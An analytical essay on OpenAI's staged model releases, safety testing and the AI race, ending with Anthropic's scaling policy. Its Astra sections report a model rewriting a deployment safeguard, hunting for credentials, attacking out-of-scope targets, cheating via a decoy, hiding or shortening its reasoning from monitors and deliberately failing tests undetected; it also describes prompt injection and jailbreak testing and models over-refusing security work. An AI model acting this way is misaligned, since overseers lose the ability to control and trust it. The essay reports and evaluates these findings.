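The table shows who got each main release first. In ChatGPT, Plus is the cheaper subscription for individuals and Pro is the more expensive one.

| Release | First users | Next users |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Plus and Team subscribers, some API developers | Enterprise and education customers, about a week later |
| Operator, 23 January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the US | Pro subscribers in other countries, about a month later |
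| Deep research, 2 February 2025 | Pro subscribers | Plus and business subscribers, 23 days later |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, API developers | Enterprise and education customers, about a week later |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Pro subscribers | Plus and Team subscribers, over the following days |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | All individual ChatGPT users, including free ones | Enterprise and education customers, about a week later |
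| Atlas browser, 21 October 2025 | Mac users, with the agent for paying subscribers only | Versions for other systems planned for later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A limited group | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations | Paying subscribers and API customers, over the following days |

OpenAI rated o1-preview medium under the first version of the framework, which had four risk levels and allowed the release of models rated medium or below. It showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but not the full text. OpenAI said this was mainly because it wanted to be able to monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation and did not want competitors to copy the reasoning.

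Agents posed a different danger because a model that can click and type can also spend money or delete files. Operator, which worked in its own browser, asked users to confirm steps such as placing an order. It gave them control to enter passwords and refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant for the model, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI used another model to check for such instructions and pause the work if it found any.

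Deep research could search the web for many minutes and write a long report. It ran on an early version of o3, so some subscribers had part of o3's abilities ten weeks before its release. OpenAI warned in the deep research system card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High level in all three categories, but used a separate model to block dangerous biological answers.

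ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with deep research's ability to gather information. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but could not rule it out. It had been preparing for a High rating since at least June, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes those preparations as stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, so that a malicious web page could not trick it into revealing what it remembered about the user.

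Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 to free users as well, without a staged rollout for individual users. It treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and used the same kinds of safeguards.

Prompt injection became more serious with Atlas, a browser where ChatGPT can act on sites the user is logged in to. OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, and made it pause on sensitive sites such as banking sites. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said at the launch that prompt injection was still unsolved. Two months later, OpenAI retrained the agent after the company's own attacking model had found new attacks that worked on the agent.

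### Trusted access

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with similar protections, followed in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

Refusals alone could not solve OpenAI's problem here, because a security engineer who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous may have to write a working attack, which is also what a criminal wants. OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people and organisations more help once they have verified who they are. By May, it also covered a specialist version of GPT-5.5. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had split its policy by field and expected law and medicine to follow. OpenAI has since created a similar programme for biology, open to vetted research organisations.

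For everyone else, OpenAI checks conversations in two steps. A fast program first decides whether a message concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of dangerous kinds of help, and blocks it if necessary. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a check on patterns in the model's internal activity that can interrupt an answer partway through. OpenAI exempts vetted users from some of these blocks, but still monitors them and forbids the most dangerous requests.

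GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also rated High in cybersecurity, came out in June 2026. OpenAI released it to a limited group first, and 9to5Mac noticed the same pattern when GPT-6 Astra appeared.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

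OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its experts had set Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could run commands on the computer outside the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

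Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited these findings as a reason to avoid the Critical rating, but it gave more weight to its own, more alarming results.

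OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use Astra only in the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT. Pro subscribers on the $100 plan could also use it in ordinary chats, for up to 50 messages a week.

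OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations. It said it would widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue once Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse.

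In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a company's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cyber requests. Individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security to get this tier.

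Such restrictions can also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might do so. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused too many requests, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

### What the refusal rates and the simulation show

On prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

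A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. OpenAI measured this rate with its other safeguards switched off. In practice, an attacker would also have to get past the filters and avoid losing their account. Four outside companies that attacked the whole system found no method that met OpenAI's definition of a serious bypass.

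OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It repeated its Deployment Simulation on 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, and had Astra and Sol continue each one from the same point. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one case, Astra had to deploy some urgent changes, but a safeguard allowed only reviewed code, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to make an exception.

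The fall is too large to be due to chance. Still, 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. If that rate held, a company that gave Astra 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about six serious incidents daily. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and included a decoy system they could attack to cheat. GPT‑6 Astra never attacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in about half of the cases, although OpenAI has published three figures for what appears to be the same test: 56% on 1 September, 55.4% in the system card and 48% on Astra's launch page.

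Britain's AISI found behaviour that OpenAI's test had not. It also gave Astra difficult hacking problems, with an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so it might have behaved better on the real internet. But a score of zero on the decoy test did not mean that Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI added a warning to this effect to the system card on 9 September, six days after the launch.

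### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra despite finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Companies read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working, because this text may reveal plans that the model's actions do not. Astra wrote less of it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and what it wrote less often contained evidence of misbehaviour.

Astra was also much better at controlling its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as writing it in alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

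A model with this ability could hide what it is doing. OpenAI told Astra to fail a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught every attack on the decoy system, since breaking into a computer is hard to disguise. They are much less effective at catching deliberate errors, which look like ordinary mistakes.

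Astra also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that without it, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave visible traces of it.

OpenAI defended the release by arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules, and that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. The second point is fair, but in one test OpenAI didn't ask Astra to hide anything. It told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and Astra wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none.

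The first point is partly circular, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging the models' reasoning. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. This probably does not explain the whole fall of 53%, since disabling a safeguard or deleting files is visible in the actions too, but it makes the improvement less certain. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, was more cautious than OpenAI. Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

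OpenAI wrote that if reasoning kept getting harder to monitor, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model was aligned. It did not specify the limit. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might monitor the model's internal activity or find ways to make it write out more of its reasoning.

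### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper alternative, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. It had rated GPT-6 Sol High in cybersecurity on 22 September. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, a level of capability that had delayed its most expensive model in August.

GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. This brought few new obligations, because the framework requires only security controls at High in this category. OpenAI would have to do much more at Critical, but by then AI would already be doing the research that safeguards have to keep up with.

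### Did one stage change the next?

OpenAI used lessons from one model to improve later ones, usually over several months. Deep research's biology results came five months before ChatGPT agent's High safeguards, and later agents kept Operator's confirmations and defences against prompt injection. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February 2026. The record supports this for GPT-5.6 and Astra, where it added specific new protections.

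Resistance to prompt injection has measurably improved. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gave attackers 15 attempts at each of a range of tasks. The attacks succeeded in 27% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, which was released about three months later.

But many of these lessons came from tests and internal use. OpenAI built Astra's decoy test after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and based the monitor it gave customers on the one it used for its staff. It also learned from public use, building some of its cyber tests from records of real use and checking Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors.

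The stages within a release are harder to defend as a way of learning. In a few days with selected organisations, OpenAI may learn that a filter blocks ordinary work, and it can adjust a filter quickly. But a few days is too short to retrain a model and test it again, and may even be too short to tell whether a repair worked. If the first organisations gave Astra 10,000 tasks, there would be about six serious incidents at the rate found in the simulation. A repair that halved the rate would leave about three in the next 10,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also announced on 3 September that paying users would follow within days, before the first organisations could have reported much.

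OpenAI's release of the restricted cyber functions comes closest to how iterative deployment is supposed to work. The company gave them to a small group, set no date for extending them to the next group, and made wider access depend on what it learned. But it has not published what result would count as the right calibration, so outsiders cannot tell whether evidence or customer demand decides when access widens.

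## Did ChatGPT's release speed up the AI race?

ChatGPT's release led Google to launch a rival chatbot under looser standards, and it probably brought some competing products forward by months. The race to build stronger models was already under way, and nobody has measured whether those models arrived sooner because of the release.

Critics of OpenAI argue that ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which led rivals to shorten their safety reviews in order to offer one. They also argue that the demand attracted investment, which produced stronger models earlier than they would otherwise have come. The evidence gets weaker with each step of this argument. The early steps can also be true without the last one, because a company can rush out a product based on a model it already has without making any model better.

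### What rivals learned from the launch

Competitors learned more about the public than about technology from ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023 Mark Riedl, the AI researcher who had criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, said that ChatGPT's technology wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had (*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a *Washington Post* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2023). Meta had released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called it boring "because it was made safe"; it changed the subject if a user asked about religion, for example.

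The *New York Times* reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its launch, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the figures. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considered this more reliable than the popular figure of 100 million. By either count, ChatGPT attracted far more interest than BlenderBot had.

LeCun's explanation makes Meta look better than it should, because BlenderBot had also made racist comments. But if a competitor believed his explanation, it had a reason to loosen its own restrictions.

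### How Google changed its reviews

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. The executives who review its most advanced technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, and chief executive Sundar Pichai brought the company's founders back to help with strategy. Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023, according to *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a chatbot in its search engine but held some other products to a lower standard, aiming to curb hateful or misleading output rather than prevent it. Google also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, the *New York Times* reported.

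Google scores products on their readiness for release. That month, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, told her reviewers that a score of 80% or 85% might now be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Products would still need 100% for child safety. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, reported her remarks.

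Employees who tested Google's chatbot, Bard, before its launch reported that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to people quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. She replied that she had added risks to the document, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Senior leaders approved what they called a limited experimental launch, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

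This is the best-supported step in the argument, because the evidence includes internal documents and Gennai's recorded words as well as accounts from anonymous employees. But the evidence is about Google's procedures, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google's earlier caution had also been partly commercial. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google could be liable if the answer is harmful. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out of its ethical AI team in 2020, said the company had previously lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT's threat to its search business gave it one. Google's ethics reviewers had little power to resist because, according to two employees who spoke to Bloomberg, reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary.

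### Microsoft had already started

Microsoft fits this chain of events less well because its push into AI began before ChatGPT's release. Its ethicists and other staff wrote warnings about a planned chatbot around May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. That summer its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a preview of OpenAI's newest model and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October the company moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups. It laid off the remaining few in March 2023, although its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

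Private access to OpenAI's technology set off Microsoft's push, which could have happened without any public release. OpenAI still bears some responsibility because it supplied the model, but that responsibility comes more from its partnership with Microsoft than from iterative deployment.

ChatGPT's success increased the urgency at Microsoft. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks.

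Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, hoped Google would respond, and told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance," as reported by Bove (2023) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*. In another interview he spoke of "a new race". The chatbot soon gave some testers hostile replies and compared one reporter to Hitler and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

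Google's haste hurt it in the same week. A promotional video for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion in market value. Investors may have been punishing Google for carelessness, which would have given it a reason to slow down, or for seeming to fall behind, which would have given it a reason to speed up.

The threat to search developed more slowly than either company had assumed. Before the end of 2023, Nadella called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). In September 2025, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the American court ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly, found that no rival had taken market share from Google. Chatbots were competing for some of the same questions but were not close to replacing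 search engines. Google had therefore lowered its standards within weeks in response to a threat that had still not ended its dominance almost three years later.

### "Decoding Intentions" and Altman's response

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), which touched on the charge that ChatGPT's release sped up the AI race. The report is about how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about AI. Toner and her colleagues proposed using costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. For instance, a company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or accept a burden that lasts for as long as it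 keeps its word.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI with Anthropic in one of their case studies. Anthropic had held back its Claude chatbot until another company released something similar, giving up revenue while it waited. The researchers considered this a more credible sign of restraint than the system card OpenAI had published with GPT-4. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

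Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the report was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to the *New York Times*. Toner defended the report as academic work.

Toner later accused Altman of lying to other board members to get her removed, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Altman reportedly described his approach as "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board. Toner has said the dispute added to a loss of trust that had built up over years.

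The affair made the passage famous, but the passage is weak evidence that ChatGPT sped up the race. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner hedged the claim with "appeared to", and they were studying how companies show restraint, not measuring how fast rivals moved. Their example also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. Anthropic's delay could last only until a less patient competitor, in this case OpenAI, released a similar product.

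Toner also said that the board did not know about ChatGPT's launch in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." If so, the board, which had a formal duty to put humanity before OpenAI's investors, had no chance to consider beforehand how rivals might react.

### Did the money follow?

Total investment in AI did not jump right after ChatGPT's launch. Companies worldwide invested $360 billion in 2021, the year before the launch, and $253 billion in 2024. They passed the 2021 record in 2025, when they invested $581.7 billion. The business blog Digital Applied (2026) takes these figures from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

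But the total covers every kind of AI, so it can stay flat while money moves from one kind to another. In 2025 generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, attracted $170.9 billion, about half of all private investment in AI, according to the newsletter summary *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*.

The clearest rise is in spending on data centres and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had grown by 70% a year since March 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Four of them could together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). The timing is consistent with the claim that ChatGPT sped up the race, but GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT,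 and the effects of the two releases cannot be separated using these figures.

The last link, whether more money led to more capable models, is the hardest to test. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had greatly accelerated the training of stronger models, one might expect growth to have sped up afterward, but a single steady rate describes the whole period fairly well.

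But keeping up a steady rate of growth takes more and more money. Suppose chips provide 40% more computing power per dollar each year. Fivefold annual growth in computing power then makes the largest training run about 3.6 times as expensive each year, so if it cost $20 million in 2022, it would cost about $900 million in 2025. A large company can find $20 million in its research budget, but it needs paying customers, or investors who expect them, to fund a $900 million run.

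ChatGPT may therefore have kept the trend going when it would otherwise have slowed. That would be consistent with the data, and it would mean that ChatGPT did lead to stronger models sooner.

### What would have happened anyway?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that other companies were already developing and releasing generative AI when ChatGPT came out. Google had judged its Meena chatbot too risky to release in 2020, but in August 2022 it began letting consumers try a limited version of a successor, LaMDA. Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, let anyone create a chatbot. Other researchers had left Google to found language-model companies such as Cohere and Adept. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had made generative AI popular. By January 2023, You.com and Perplexity were offering search through a chatbot.

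According to the *New York Times* story that Willison summarised, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Brockman later recalled that OpenAI wanted to get its infrastructure working before GPT-4, but it could have had both motives. If OpenAI was already reacting to rivals, ChatGPT's release was a result of the race as well as a cause of it.

Secrecy could also have led to a larger shock. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT and GPT-4 private for two years, Google would have suddenly discovered that it was several steps behind, and might have cut far more corners to catch up. This is a good reason not to build up a long secret lead, but a weaker defence of launching ChatGPT in November 2022, because OpenAI already intended to release GPT-4. Without ChatGPT, the shock would probably have come a few months later and been somewhat larger.

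The last column of the table estimates what would have happened if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT but had otherwise kept to its plans.

| Development | Position before ChatGPT | What happened | Likely outcome without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Trained by about August 2022 | Released in March 2023 | About the same date |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Planned by about May 2022 | Announced in February 2023 | First half of 2023 |
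| Google's chatbot | LaMDA available in a limited test app | Bard opened in March 2023 | Later in 2023, after stricter review |
| Anthropic's Claude | Built but held back | Released after ChatGPT | Soon after another company released a similar model |
| Surge in data-centre spending | Microsoft already investing in OpenAI | 70% growth a year from March 2023 | Probably later, by an unknown amount |

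*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", because it still had many problems. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. If Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's launch, ChatGPT hardly changed the date but made Google accept a worse product. If he was counting from Bard's launch, ChatGPT caused Google to release Bard a few months early.

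Pichai has an interest in making Google's lag look short. Google had kept its chatbots from the general public since 2020. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, a date it missed.

The estimates in the table would change if OpenAI had released nothing at all. Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, so neither it nor GPT-4 would have put pressure on Google, which might have stayed cautious for much longer. Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories with readers, said that OpenAI "forced Google to productize", according to TechTarget's *ChatGPT advanced AI, but OpenAI faces hurdles in keeping lead*. In the same article, the analyst Bradley Shimmin thought that AI would have reached the same point without the partnerships between AI start-ups and cloud companies, though perhaps not as quickly. OpenAI's releases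 together probably accelerated the field more than the launch of ChatGPT did by itself.

### The spread of reasoning models

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, is a second test because rivals again responded quickly. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later, on 20 November. Google followed in December.

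On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. R1 briefly matched the best American model in February, according to the newsletter summary of the Stanford survey. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, and CSET described it as the first public "hybrid" model, able to answer immediately or reason at length.

OpenAI tried to make o1 difficult to copy by hiding its full reasoning, and it did not publish the details of the model's training. But competitors still learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, and that the results kept improving as the model got more training and more time to think. Laboratories that had been unsure whether to commit months of work and computing power to this approach now knew that it worked.

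The timing suggests that making the results public mattered. OpenAI had convincing results in mid-2023 and kept them private for 14 months. No competitor released a comparable model in that time, but one did within ten weeks of the results becoming public.

However, ten weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and later used it to train R1. It had probably done much of the work before o1-preview came out, and other labs had language models good enough to try something similar. OpenAI's release probably saved its competitors some months, but it is impossible to tell how many from the dates alone.

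OpenAI's reasoning model is better evidence than ChatGPT that a release helps rivals build stronger models, and not only launch existing ones sooner. It showed them that a research method worked, whereas ChatGPT showed demand for a kind of product that Google and Meta already knew how to build.

It also shows that the first company has little control over what follows. OpenAI ran o1 on its own computers, but DeepSeek gave away a comparable model that anyone could run and alter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. With a gap this small, OpenAI could slow the spread of a new method by delaying a release, but probably not for long unless other leading developers also waited.

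### Speeding up a race, starting it and making it normal

There is good evidence that ChatGPT's release sped up product launches and Google's reviews. It plausibly sped up investment too. The claim that it sped up progress in model capabilities rests mostly on the argument that someone had to pay for the next training run.

Little evidence supports the charge that ChatGPT started the AI race. OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned of a competitive race, Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and computing power was growing fast by 2020. ChatGPT did start a contest for chatbot users, which is what Nadella meant by a new race in search. In 2025 Mehta found that the market for generative AI was "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital.

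It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT made racing normal. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter that called for a pause and described developers as "locked in an out-of-control race", as quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom". These statements show that critics were alarmed, but they are not evidence that companies had changed their standards.

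Google's behaviour is evidence that ChatGPT's release sped up the AI race. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. OpenAI later came under the same competitive pressure, and Google's progress led Altman to declare a "code red" in December 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which had once held back Claude, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. It now promised to delay only while it believed it had a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). By making delay depend on its competitors' progress, Anthropic accepted racing as normal. But this change came more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and in that time Chinese developers caught up and several other companies released leading models, so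 ChatGPT was at most one cause among several.

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if deployment accelerated an unsafe race. By then, Google had been under its code red for two months, and Nadella had declared a new race a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had not said how it would recognise an unsafe race, and it released GPT-4 the next month.

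## What did other AI developers do?

Most leading developers now release stronger models every few months, but few follow all of OpenAI's doctrine. Anthropic comes closest. In 2026 it gave a dangerous model to selected organisations and built stronger safeguards before releasing a public version. Google has sometimes published safety documents weeks after the model. Meta and several Chinese companies have released model weights that they can't recall, and xAI has repeatedly released models first and fixed problems later.

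Altman wrote in OpenAI's December 2025 anniversary essay that iterative deployment was one of the company's best decisions and had become the industry standard, but he didn't name any other company that had adopted it.

A company may release models often just because its competitors do. To practice iterative deployment, it also has to watch how people use each model, use what it learns to change the next one, and be able to hold back or withdraw a model if the results are bad.

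### Anthropic and the first Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that in the summer of 2022 the company, then about 50 people, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. Amodei decided not to release it.

Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". Claude came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT. Amodei told the story again on a podcast in February 2026, and NDTV reported that Anthropic had lost its chance to lead the market because of the delay.

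This is mostly Amodei's own account, and it flatters Anthropic. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to run a popular chatbot, since demand overwhelmed OpenAI's systems. But Anthropic had a working model and waited, and most developers can't show that they did the same. Amodei feared that an early release would make competitors hurry and leave society less time, whereas OpenAI argued that releasing early would give society more.

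Anthropic nevertheless kept building stronger models. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced systems. This is a stronger argument for training such models than for selling them, although sales pay for the training.

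### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made safeguards depend on what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

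Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. If the industry has a written standard, these commitments are a better candidate than iterative deployment, because they cover when developers must hold a model back, while iterative deployment is a case for releasing one.

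Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, which it began using in May 2025. But the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

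On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with narrower ones. Its further reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. A RAND report had found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

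- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

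Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish a highly capable model, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Anthropic doesn't have to delay, because it has no lead and its competitors aren't all careful. If the careless rival dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the other rival. A single careless competitor can therefore remove the duty to wait, though a delay might matter most in a close race with such a competitor.

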